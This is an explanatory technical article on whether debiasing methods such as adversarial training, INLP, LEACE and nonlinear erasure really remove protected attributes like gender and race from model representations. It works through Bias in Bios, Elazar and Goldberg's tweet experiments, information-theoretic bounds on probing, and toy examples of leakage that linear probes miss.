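# Testing whether debiased representations still contain protected information

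## What does it mean for a debiased representation to still contain protected information?

Most machine-learning models use an encoder to turn an input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then make their prediction from that vector. The vector is called the representation of the input, and it often contains more information than the task needs. For example, if a model predicts people's jobs from their biographies, its representations may well also be usable to predict their gender. Gender is here a protected attribute, meaning a property, like race, that the representation should not reveal. Debiasing methods try to remove such information from the representation, or at least to stop the model from relying on it.

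To check whether a debiasing method worked, researchers usually train a separate classifier, called a probe. As Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the technique, the researcher freezes the original model, collects the vectors it computes, and trains the probe to predict the protected property from those vectors alone. If the probe predicts gender well, the vectors still contain information about gender, but a poor result is much harder to interpret.

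### Guessing a profession from a biography

The standard example is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography began with a sentence naming the person's occupation. The researchers removed that sentence and trained models on the remaining text to predict which of 28 occupations the person had. They took gender from the pronouns and acknowledge that the resulting binary label is a simplification. The occupations vary widely in size, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers.

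Concern about automated recruiting motivated the dataset. Software that sorts candidates by occupation should recognise a surgeon whether the text contains "he" or "she". One classifier, which used a record of which words occur in the text, recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on 65% of the biographies, used 10% for tuning, and tested on the remaining 25%. A classifier can memorise its training examples, so only its score on new biographies is a useful measure of its performance. The same is true of probes. A held-out probe is one that is trained from scratch after debiasing and scored on new examples.

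An obvious remedy is to delete the giveaways. The researchers removed first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mr", then trained classifiers to predict gender from what was left. For this they used a balanced sample, with equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. The word-record classifier reached 65.5% and a neural network 68.2%. Words like "husband", "mother" and "women" were still there to give gender away. (The network learned its own representation while learning to predict gender, so the 68.2% describes what the scrubbed text reveals, and not what a profession model happened to keep.)

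Those two figures need to be compared with a baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, which is 50% on a balanced sample. Leakage is the probe's accuracy minus this baseline, so a probe that scores 56% on balanced data shows 6 points of leakage. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a version of the biographies in which 53.7% of the subjects are men. Always answering "man" scores 53.7% there, so 56% accuracy would mean 2.3 points of leakage.

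Simai and colleagues describe about 56% as roughly chance. That is fair as a loose description, but whether the 2.3-point gap is noise depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 test biographies, the standard error of an accuracy near one half is about 1.6 points, so the gap would mean little. With the 99,335 that De-Arteaga and colleagues set aside for testing, the standard error is about 0.16 points, and the gap would be a small but real leak.

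### Three ways of taking gender out

One family of methods trains the model against an adversary. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) gave this approach a form that later work adopted. For the biographies, an encoder would compute a vector, a predictor would use it to predict profession, and a third network, the training-time adversary, would use it to predict gender. Training alternates between improving the adversary's predictions and changing the encoder so that the predictor does well and the adversary does badly. The encoder's objective has to include predicting profession because otherwise the encoder could defeat any adversary by outputting the same vector for everybody. Edwards and Storkey note that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too strong and uninformative gradients if it is too weak. Even when the adversary fails, the vector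 may still contain information about gender. In a 2018 experiment, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg found that freshly trained classifiers could often still recover the protected attribute.

Projection methods leave the encoder alone and edit the vectors it produces. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights $w$ pick out a direction in the space, and they subtract from every vector $x$ its component along that direction:

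$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

That classifier now gives the same output for everyone. Another direction often still predicts gender, so they train a new classifier on the edited vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat the process. For biographies represented by BERT, a widely used language model, they trained 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces the loop with a single formula that changes the vectors as little as possible. Both methods aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of gender does better than a constant guess.

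Nonlinear erasure aims to remove all statistical dependence between a representation and the protected attribute, including dependence that linear methods can't detect. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measure this dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. Roughly, it passes the vectors and the gender labels through a large family of smooth nonlinear functions and adds up the squared covariances between the results. With a suitable choice of functions, its true value is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent. Akbari and colleagues train a series of encoders to lower this measure for gender while keeping it high for profession and for the original vector. They also found that earlier nonlinear methods had left men and women distinguishable within each profession.

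Simai and colleagues penalise the same measure but preserve the rest of the vector differently. A decoder has to rebuild the original vector from the erased vector and the true gender label. Because the label supplies gender, the erased vector doesn't have to contain it. On BERT vectors, at a gender accuracy of about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% with this method, compared with 56% and 61% for the two versions of Obliviator.

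Other methods leave the vectors unchanged and reweight, resample or relabel the training examples so that gender becomes a less useful cue.

### What would count as gone

Write $Z$ for the representation and $S$ for the protected attribute. The strictest standard is full guardedness: $Z$ and $S$ are statistically independent, and no predictor of any kind beats the baseline. In the language of information theory the condition is $I(Z;S) = 0$, where $I$ is the mutual information:

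$$I(Z;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

$H(S)$, the entropy of the attribute, measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about someone's gender before seeing the vector. $H(S \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty left afterwards. With 53.7% men, $H(S)$ is 0.996 bits, and full guardedness means that the vector removes none of it. A row of zeros for every biography would pass, so the standard makes sense only next to some measure of what the vector is still good for. (What Simai and colleagues call "perfect nonlinear guardedness" builds this in. On top of zero mutual information, it requires the vector to keep as much about the original input as any gender-free vector could.)

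Accuracy is an imperfect substitute for mutual information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, a 2022 paper on probing methods, warns that accuracy can mislead when the groups are uneven in size. For example, one set of tweets that Simai and colleagues use is about 63% Standard American English and 37% African-American English, with dialect standing in for race. Suppose the representation sorted the tweets into two equal halves, one 75% Standard and the other 51%. The best guess for every tweet would still be "Standard", so the best possible accuracy would be 63%, the same as the baseline, and measured leakage would be zero. Yet the representation would carry about 0.045 bits of information about dialect. A probe that outputs probabilities could detect this information if the researcher scored it on how good those probabilities are.

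Nobody can compute $H(S \mid Z)$ directly for real data, because that would take the true probability of each gender given each possible vector. A probe supplies an estimate of those probabilities, $q$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, work out what such an estimate is worth. The probe's average log loss, $H_q(S \mid Z)$, splits into two parts:

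$$H_q(S \mid Z) = H(S \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)\big]$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities $q$ lie from the true ones $p$. It is never negative, so the probe's loss can only overstate the remaining uncertainty. It follows that

$$I(Z;S) \ge H(S) - H_q(S \mid Z)$$

For example, if a gender probe on the biographies has a loss of 0.946 bits on held-out examples, the vectors contain at least 0.05 bits about gender, give or take sampling error, which is evidence of leakage. If its loss is 0.996 bits, the vectors contain at least zero bits, which is true of any vectors. The second result could occur because the vectors contain no gender information, or because the probe was too weak or too badly trained to extract it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe available, since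 a better probe brings the bound closer to the true value.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied their projection method to single-word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the gender associated with each word from 100% to 49.3%. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, a more flexible classifier, also did no better than chance. But a neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A researcher who had run only the first two tests could have wrongly concluded that the vectors no longer contained gender information, because the linear and nonlinear results agreed.

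Belrose and colleagues point out that, in an extreme case, a vector could in principle hold the attribute in encrypted form. The mutual information between the vector and the attribute would be above zero, but no feasible probe could recover the attribute. So no number of failed probes can establish full guardedness. Whether that matters depends on why someone wanted the attribute removed.

### Privacy, fair decisions and misleading cues

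Privacy requires that nobody who obtains the vectors can recover the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. The vectors may also reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, which is evidence of past invasive treatment. A participating site knows which of its own patients had one, so it can train a classifier on their vectors and apply it to everybody else's. It can use any kind of classifier, and it may also know the diagnoses.

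A privacy test therefore has to imitate the strongest plausible attacker, including any side information that attacker would have. He and colleagues stress that even then, an attack that does no better than chance is necessary but not sufficient for independence, because the attacker may have missed something. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes the same difficulty for regulators who have to certify a dataset as safe to use, because a later user with a more powerful model than the one used to hide the attribute may recover it.

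Fairness of decisions is a property of the model's outputs, so a probe on the vectors measures it only indirectly. It has several definitions, which can conflict. Statistical parity requires the model to give a certain answer at the same rate for men and women. Full guardedness guarantees this, since nothing computed from $Z$ alone can depend on gender if $Z$ does not. But only 14.6% of the surgeons in the biography test data are women, so if men and women are about equally common in the data overall, labelling equal shares of each "surgeon" would misclassify many people. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead measured the gap in true positive rates, which here is the difference between the shares of male and female surgeons that the model correctly identifies. The model identifies 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, so women make up just 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly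 identifies. A recruiter relying on it would see a profession even more male than the real one.

This gap can change even when a gender probe's score does not. After linear erasure, Belrose and colleagues saw the gap, averaged over professions as a root mean square, drop from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting did not change the vectors, so any gender probe would have scored the same before and after. Ravfogel and colleagues also say that their method tends to improve fairness measures, but that they did not design it to guarantee them.

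The third goal is robustness, for which the attribute need not be sensitive. It can be a text's genre, or any other cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A profession model that relies on "she" to predict "nurse" will make more mistakes in a country where many nurses are men. The direct test is to measure the model's accuracy on data where the cue is uninformative or misleading. A model could pass this test even if its vectors still revealed gender perfectly, as long as its final layer ignored that information.

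### Encoded and used

An attribute is encoded if a probe can predict it from the representation, and used if changing it changes the model's output. A model must encode an attribute to use it, because the output comes from the representation, but it can encode an attribute without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that later parts of a model never use. According to Belinkov, probing can't show whether a model uses an attribute because the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, so the probe's accuracy describes the vectors but not how the model reaches its predictions. He cites his study with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy, in which models learned a task from data where some linguistic property took the same value in every example, so the property could not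 have helped with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors.

Testing whether a model uses gender information requires an intervention. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped explicit gender words such as "he" and "she", and left the rest unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-record classifier, 12.2% with averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the neural network, so all three models used the explicit gender words. These percentages underestimate how much the models used gender overall, because the swap leaves "husband" unchanged and a prediction can shift considerably without changing the predicted occupation.

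Researchers can also erase an attribute inside a model and measure how its predictions change. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time, word prediction worsened most at layer 11, though linear probes detected part of speech best at earlier layers. A model may therefore not rely on an attribute most at the layer where a probe detects it best.

Privacy depends on whether a representation encodes protected information. Someone who cares only about the decisions of one fixed model can tolerate encoded information that the model doesn't use. The refitted profession classifier is a reason for caution, though, because another classifier could use information that the first one didn't.

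These tests are also hard to check on real biographies because no one knows how much gender information a given text holds, or whether a phrase about working with children is evidence of a profession, a gender, or both. In a synthetic dataset with controlled bias, the researcher writes the rule that determines the correct answer and sets how strongly the unwanted cue correlates with it. Simai and colleagues ran a small simulation of this kind, in which the protected attribute depended on one of three hidden numbers to an adjustable degree. After erasure, a probe for the attribute stayed near chance at every setting. That number became harder to recover as its tie to the attribute grew stronger, while the other two stayed almost perfectly recoverable. On real biographies, they could have measured the drop in profession accuracy, but not whether the method had removed only what it had to.

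## Why can the adversary used in training not certify its own success?

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that the adversary's accuracy during training can be a badly misleading test of whether protected information has been removed. The adversary is a classifier that predicts the protected attribute throughout training, so a researcher can watch its accuracy fall and stop once it does no better than guessing. In their main example, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0% on an attribute with a 50% baseline. They then trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%.

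### How adversarial removal works

Write $h(x)$ for the vector that the encoder computes from an input $x$. The task classifier $c$ uses it to predict the task label $y$, and the adversary $a$ uses it to predict the protected attribute $s$. Let $L$ be the cross-entropy loss, which is low when a classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The adversary's objective is

$$\min_{a}\; L\big(a(h(x)), s\big)$$

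and the encoder and task classifier share another:

$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L\big(c(h(x)), y\big) - \lambda\, L\big(a(h(x)), s\big)$$

The minus sign means that the encoder's objective improves when the adversary's loss goes up. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters relative to task performance.

The adversary is trained to lower its loss and the encoder to raise it, so ordinary training on a single sum of losses won't work. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky's gradient-reversal layer (2015) solves this problem. It sits between the encoder and the adversary, and passes the vector through unchanged when the model makes predictions. When training runs backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change, the adversary's weights get the normal correction, which improves its predictions. The layer then multiplies the correction by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the encoder,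 so the encoder's weights change in the direction that makes the adversary worse. A single backward pass therefore trains all three parts. With $\lambda = 0$, the adversary still learns but has no effect on the encoder.

### Tweets, race, gender and age

Elazar and Goldberg had credit scoring and hiring in mind but knew of no suitable public data for either, so they used tweets. Their race labels came from DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets in which a model had estimated each author's likely race from location and wording. They kept tweets labelled African-American English or Standard American English with over 80% confidence, and used these categories as proxies for Black and white authors. Because the labels depended partly on wording, the text predicts them unusually well, and a network trained directly to do so reached 83.9% accuracy. Gender and age labels came from PAN16, which contains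 tweets by 436 users whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. Direct training reached 67.7% accuracy for gender and 64.8% for age (18 to 34 against 35 and over).

They took the labels for two tasks from the tweets themselves. For sentiment, they deleted the emojis and had the model predict whether these had been positive or negative. For mention detection, they deleted the @-names and had it predict whether the tweet had contained any. DIAL supplied about 166,000 training tweets and PAN16 about 160,000, with 10,000 more from each for development. The task label and the attribute were each balanced, and knowing one did not help predict the other.

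The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a vector after each word. The final vector had 300 numbers. The classifier and the adversary were small networks with one hidden layer each. After training, Elazar and Goldberg encoded all the tweets and trained a held-out probe, which they call an attacker. It had access to the vectors but not to the tweets or the encoder.

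They first tested encoders trained without an adversary. When the encoder was trained only for sentiment, the probe predicted race from its vectors with 64.5% accuracy, even though race was useless for predicting the sentiment labels. Probes reached 84.7% for race on vectors from DeepMoji, a published encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. That is about as accurate as training on race directly.

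With the adversary switched on, its accuracy dropped early in training and then hovered around 50%. Task accuracy fell a little as well. Anyone following these curves would have concluded that race was gone, but the held-out probe beat 50% for every pair of task and attribute:

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, with adversary |
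|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

With 10,000 development tweets, the standard error is about half a point, so even the 56.0% is far too high to be noise. The adversary did reduce leakage on sentiment and race, from 14.5 points to 6.0. On gender it reduced leakage only from 10.1 points to 8.5, although the published gaps imply that the adversary's own accuracy ended within a point of chance.

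Elazar and Goldberg also applied the attacker for sentiment and race to 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, and there it did better still, at 59.7%. (A 2019 re-examination of the mention-detection results disputed how far such probes generalise beyond this particular sample of tweets.)

Some people can also be much more exposed than an average attacker accuracy of 56% suggests. The researchers repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on the label for 946 tweets, and that label was correct for 776 of them, or 82%. If the attackers had been flipping coins independently, they would have reached this level of agreement on about 215 tweets, and half of those labels would have been wrong.

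### Why a new probe finds what the adversary missed

The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the adversary, so neither a more powerful model nor more examples can explain the gap. The difference was that the attacker trained on fixed vectors, while the encoder kept changing as the adversary learned.

In theory, adversarial removal finds the best possible adversary for every possible encoder, then picks the encoder whose best adversary performs worst. Edwards and Storkey wrote in 2015 that training the adversary to a global optimum for each encoder was unrealistic, and they alternated single training steps for the encoder and adversary instead. Gradient reversal makes a similar compromise. At each step the encoder only has to make the current adversary perform worse, and it can do that by moving the information to a part of the representation that the adversary doesn't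 yet use.

A toy case shows how far this can go. Suppose the representation is one number, $z = a s$, where $s$ is $+1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other. The adversary has one weight, $w$, and guesses the group from the sign of $wz$. Unless $a$ is exactly zero, $z$ gives the group away completely. Leave out the task, set $\lambda = 1$, and let both sides take very small steps of equal size. The updates are then

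$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{a}{1+e^{wa}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{-w}{1+e^{wa}}$$

and it follows that $a^2 + w^2$ never changes. The pair $(a, w)$ goes round and round in a circle and never gets to $a = 0$. While $a$ and $w$ have the same sign the adversary is right about everybody, and while they have opposite signs it is wrong about everybody. If the circle is small, these phases take about equally long, so the adversary's accuracy averages out at roughly 50%. But freeze the encoder at almost any moment and a new probe will score 100%. A different $\lambda$ only turns the circle into an ellipse.

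Real encoders have a task to do and hundreds of dimensions, so they may not circle in such a regular way. Still, the example shows that an adversary can score at chance while the representation leaks all the protected information. It also shows why a score well below chance doesn't mean the information is gone, because reversing all the adversary's answers would give a good classifier. Elazar and Goldberg therefore counted probe scores below 50% as just as informative as scores above it.

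They did not test the moving-target explanation directly, but they did test the obvious alternative, overfitting. The encoder may have learned to remove the attributes completely from its representations of the training tweets but not from those of the development tweets. In that case, a probe trained and tested only on the training tweets should do no better than chance. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and scored them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for race on the mention task, so the encoder had not fully removed the attributes even from its representations of the training tweets.

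Some of the leftover information seems to have come from rare words. Tweets contained rarer words when the attackers labelled them consistently than when the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that a rare word strongly associated with one group gets too few updates during training for the adversary to neutralise it. Rare words can explain only part of the leakage, because when they swapped the word vectors of a leaky encoder and a better-guarded one, most of the leakage stayed with the leaky encoder's LSTM. The leaky LSTM with guarded word vectors gave 67.8%, and the guarded LSTM with leaky word vectors gave 59.3%.

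### Better adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg first tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to between 500 and 8,000, while leaving the attacker at 300. On sentiment and race, no larger adversary beat the original. On gender, 8,000 units lowered the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%, and on age, 500 units lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%. But accuracy did not fall steadily as the adversary grew. With 5,000 units, the attacker recovered age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly higher than from an encoder trained without an adversary.

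Changing $\lambda$ had similarly erratic effects. They tried values from 0.5 to 5. For sentiment and race, none improved on the default of 1, and at 5 the model stopped learning sentiment. For gender, a value of 1.5 gave a probe score of 54.9%. For age, a value of 5 gave 53.2%, the lowest score they report for that attribute, but task accuracy fell from 72.5% to 69.0%.

Their own proposal was an ensemble of adversaries that start from different random weights, so that each might pick up a different aspect of the vector. Five adversaries gave 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. For race, two adversaries did worse than one (57.4%). Larger ensembles also made training fragile. With five adversaries, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the model never learned the task. Combining the remedies did not help, nor did resetting the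 adversary's weights at intervals or giving it a head start. The moving-target account would explain why the head start failed, since the encoder begins to shift as soon as the reversed gradient reaches it.

*BLIND* (2022), a study of debiasing without demographic labels, encountered the same instability and dropped adversarial training as impractical for its task.

The best settings left between 3 and 5 points of leakage. The ensemble of five did best for race and gender, and a $\lambda$ of 5 did best for age. These figures probably understate the leakage a little, because the best of 14 settings was chosen on the same development tweets used to measure it. Close agreement between the adversary and the probe is also a poor basis for choosing a setting, because it can mean that both classifiers detect the leak. For gender, the 5,000-unit adversary came within 1.6 points of the probe and the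 ensemble of five only within 3.0, yet the ensemble leaked less.

### When the attribute helps with the task

Balanced data are a best case. In a real collection of CVs, few of the managers may be women, and gender then helps a model predict who is a manager. Elazar and Goldberg simulated this imbalance by drawing 80% of one task class from one group and 20% from the other, and reversing the proportions in the second class. This raised the task-attribute correlation $\kappa$, how often the two labels agree, from 0.5 to 0.8.

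They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, because skewed data can make a vector seem to leak race when it doesn't. Imagine a vector that records sentiment perfectly and contains nothing else about race. On the skewed data, an attacker could read the sentiment, guess the group that usually goes with it, and be right 80% of the time. This would look like severe leakage, even though the vector held only what the task required. On balanced data the same strategy scores 50%, so any higher score must come from further information about race.

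Even by this stricter measure, the skewed data produced more leakage. Without an adversary, the probe recovered race from the sentiment vectors with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 64.5% without the skew. One standard adversary reduced that to 60.6%. Larger adversaries left more leakage than this, at 63.8% to 69.4%, and so did every other value of $\lambda$ for which the model still learned the task. An ensemble of five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy to 58.6%, but task accuracy fell to 71.5%, from 79.5% with no adversary.

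This is roughly what one should expect, because information about race improves the encoder's sentiment predictions here, so the two terms of its objective conflict. On the balanced tweets, that information did not help with the task. Later theoretical work proved that adversarial removal can fail even in simple settings when the protected attribute is correlated with the task label.

### The held-out test

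Elazar and Goldberg concluded that an externally trained attacker has to verify the adversary's score, preferably on unseen data. To do this, a researcher freezes the encoder, trains a new probe from scratch and scores it on examples that neither the encoder nor the probe has seen. The result is most informative when compared with the baseline and with the score of the same kind of probe on an encoder trained without debiasing. If the attribute is correlated with the task, the probe's data should be balanced.

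This takes little compute compared with training the model, but many papers still omit it. *FADE* (2025), which describes a way to remove concepts from image generators, reports driving its own discriminator's accuracy to near 50%, "indicating effective removal". Its supporting argument uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It claims that if the discriminator can't exceed 55%, then images generated with and without the concept as a condition are at most 0.1 apart. That is true of the best possible discriminator, whose accuracy on balanced groups is exactly $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. For any particular discriminator, an accuracy of 55% proves only that the distance is *at least* 0.1. In the Twitter experiment, the adversary's 49.0% gave no useful upper bound on the distance between the two groups' vectors, whereas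 the attacker's 56.0% showed that it was at least about 0.12.

Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, used gradient reversal in a model that ranks areas of Bangladesh for flood aid, with the district as the protected attribute. They cite the adversary's rising loss as evidence that the encoder hides the district. They also found that the largest difference between districts' average predicted damage fell by 41.6%. This result concerns the model's outputs and doesn't depend on the adversary. A held-out probe would have worked poorly here because the test set has 17 areas from 11 districts.

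The omission is easier to fix in Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. Using 24,000 synthetic CVs, they trained gender classifiers on biography vectors from nine language models, together with other CV features. Accuracy was 97% to 99.5% on the original biographies and still 74.5% to 80.2% after names, pronouns and titles were removed. They then applied gradient reversal, but judged it by the fairness of the hiring scores and not with a new gender probe on the resulting vectors. The scores became more even on the original biographies. With RoBERTa's vectors, for example, the gap between the shares of the best-qualified men and women who reached the top 100 shrank from 54.5 percentage points to 21.2. A classifier like the ones they had already trained could have measured how much gender information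 the vectors still contained.

When researchers train a new classifier on the debiased representations, it tends to recover protected information that the adversary no longer could. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while an adversary tried to predict sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. The adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true values as training went on, but a logistic regression trained afterwards on the encoder's vectors still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Paul and colleagues mention limited adversary capacity as one possible cause. It is unlikely to be the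 main one, because the adversary was a network with several layers and logistic regression is a much simpler classifier.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compares an adversary's score with the scores of five kinds of probe. On census data, with a method that makes the representation independent of the attribute overall, the adversary had a balanced accuracy of 0.55. The probes had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.58, where AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and 0.5 is guessing. These scores roughly agree, but among people with the same task label, a probe reached an AUC of 0.85, so a researcher who tests only the whole population can miss a large leak within each class.

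Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test on a large language model in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to summarise hospital stays. During training, they attached an adversary through a gradient-reversal layer to the vector at the last word of the prompt. The adversary predicted the patient's recorded race from five balanced categories, so chance accuracy was 20%. Afterwards they trained separate linear and nonlinear probes on 20,000 examples and tested them on 2,500 from other patients.

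After 1,200 training steps the probes were close to chance, at 20.3% and 20.6%. After 2,000 steps they had risen to 22.7% and 22.8%, about the same as for a model whose encoder had received no adversarial gradient (23.0% and 21.9%). Liu and colleagues call this a rebound and recommend choosing the stopping point with a probe. But the rebound is small and could be partly noise, since the linear probe on the 1,200-step model scored 2 points higher on the validation patients (22.3%) than on the test patients. That gap also shows why a probe used to choose the model shouldn't supply the final score on the same examples. The results are clearer for a larger $\lambda$ of 0.5, where the linear probe still scored 22.8% while the summaries' overlap with the doctors' own fell by about half.

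Their starting leakage was only about 3 points, so there was little to remove. Leakage was much higher for recorded gender, and a stronger adversary lowered a linear probe's accuracy only from 76.9% to 70.0%, against a baseline of 50%. The same model also produces a second vector, the average over all the words of the prompt, which systems often store for search. A probe on that vector identified gender with 99.7% accuracy before adversarial training and 99.5% after. For race, attaching the adversary to the averaged vector still left the linear probe's accuracy at 30.8% or higher. A hospital that exports the averaged vector therefore can't rely on a test of the last-word vector.

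## What does a linear probe miss?

A linear probe predicts the protected attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. Linear probes are quick to train and easy to analyse, and the best-known mathematical guarantees about erasure are about them. But a linear probe may do no better than guessing even when the representation fully determines the attribute.

### Two coordinates and their product

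Suppose a representation has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the other, and the protected attribute is their product, $s = x_1 x_2$. One group sits at the corners $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ of a square, and the other at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Anyone who has the vector can recover the group by multiplying its coordinates.

Both groups have the same mean, $(0,0)$, and neither coordinate has any covariance with the attribute. For the first coordinate,

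$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, s) = \mathbb{E}[x_1 \cdot x_1 x_2] = \mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0$$

Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, computes a score $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$ and turns it into a probability. The probe predicts $+1$ when the score is positive, so $s f$ is positive where the probe is right and negative where it is wrong. The average of $s f$ over the four corners is zero for any weights, so any confidence in the right answer at some corners comes with equal confidence in the wrong answer at others. A confident mistake raises log loss more than an equally confident correct answer lowers it. The loss is therefore lowest when $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are all zero and the probe gives everybody a probability of 50%. That loss is 1 bit, the same as without the vector.

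A network with two hidden units, unlike a linear probe, can separate the two groups. One unit computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and the other computes $\max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$. Their sum is 2 for everyone in one group and 0 for everyone in the other.

A linear rule can still achieve better-than-chance accuracy here. The rule that predicts $s = +1$ when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $s = -1$ otherwise is wrong only at $(-1,-1)$, so it is 75% accurate. Logistic regression doesn't learn this rule because the score $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ has the correct sign with magnitude 1 at three corners but the wrong sign with magnitude 3 at the fourth, which gives an average loss of 1.44 bits. Multiplying the score by a small positive number brings the loss down towards 1 bit but never below it, and leaves the accuracy at 75%. Linear guardedness is a condition on loss, so this representation satisfies it despite the accuracy of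 the linear rule.

The four corners rarely have exactly equal counts in a finite sample, and when the counts are nearly equal, logistic regression correctly classifies only the over-represented corners. Its accuracy on new data can then be 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on chance, while its loss stays close to 1 bit. A researcher who reports only accuracy could see a large leak in one run and none in the next.

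### Removing one direction at a time

The projection method from *Null It Out* is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues train a linear classifier and remove every vector's component along the classifier's weights $w$. This moves each vector to the nearest point in the classifier's null space, the set of vectors $x$ with $w \cdot x = 0$. They continue for a fixed number of rounds or until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the majority class.

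Each new classifier's weights are at right angles to those of every earlier classifier, so the rounds combine into a single matrix that can debias any new vector in one step. When the attribute has two values, each round removes one dimension, so the 300 rounds on BERT's biography vectors removed up to 300 of their 768 dimensions.

A second small example shows why INLP needs more than one round, and how repeated rounds can remove information the task needs. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ or $-1$ at random and carry that information. Let $x_2 = x_1 + s$, where the attribute $s$ is again $+1$ or $-1$ but is now independent of $x_1$. A linear classifier can recover the attribute perfectly by computing $x_2 - x_1$. INLP removes that direction, which leaves both coordinates equal to $x_1 + s/2$. The two groups still have different means, so a second classifier still achieves a lower loss than a constant guess.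 Removing its direction as well leaves $(0,0)$ for everybody, which erases $x_1$ along with the attribute.

INLP removed the direction that the classifier used, but the group means, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, differed along $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero would have made them equal in one step and left $x_1$ unchanged. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on gender in word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. Removing only the direction joining the two group means guarded gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of stereotyped word associations, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that it had removed subtler forms of bias, partly because most of its effects appeared only after it had already guarded gender from linear classifiers.

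### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues proved that the means are all that matters to a linear predictor. In *LEACE* they show that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss.
- Every group has the same mean vector.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute.
- Every linear score has the same average in every group.

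A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of their losses. Log loss and squared error are convex, but the error rate, which counts a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0, is not.

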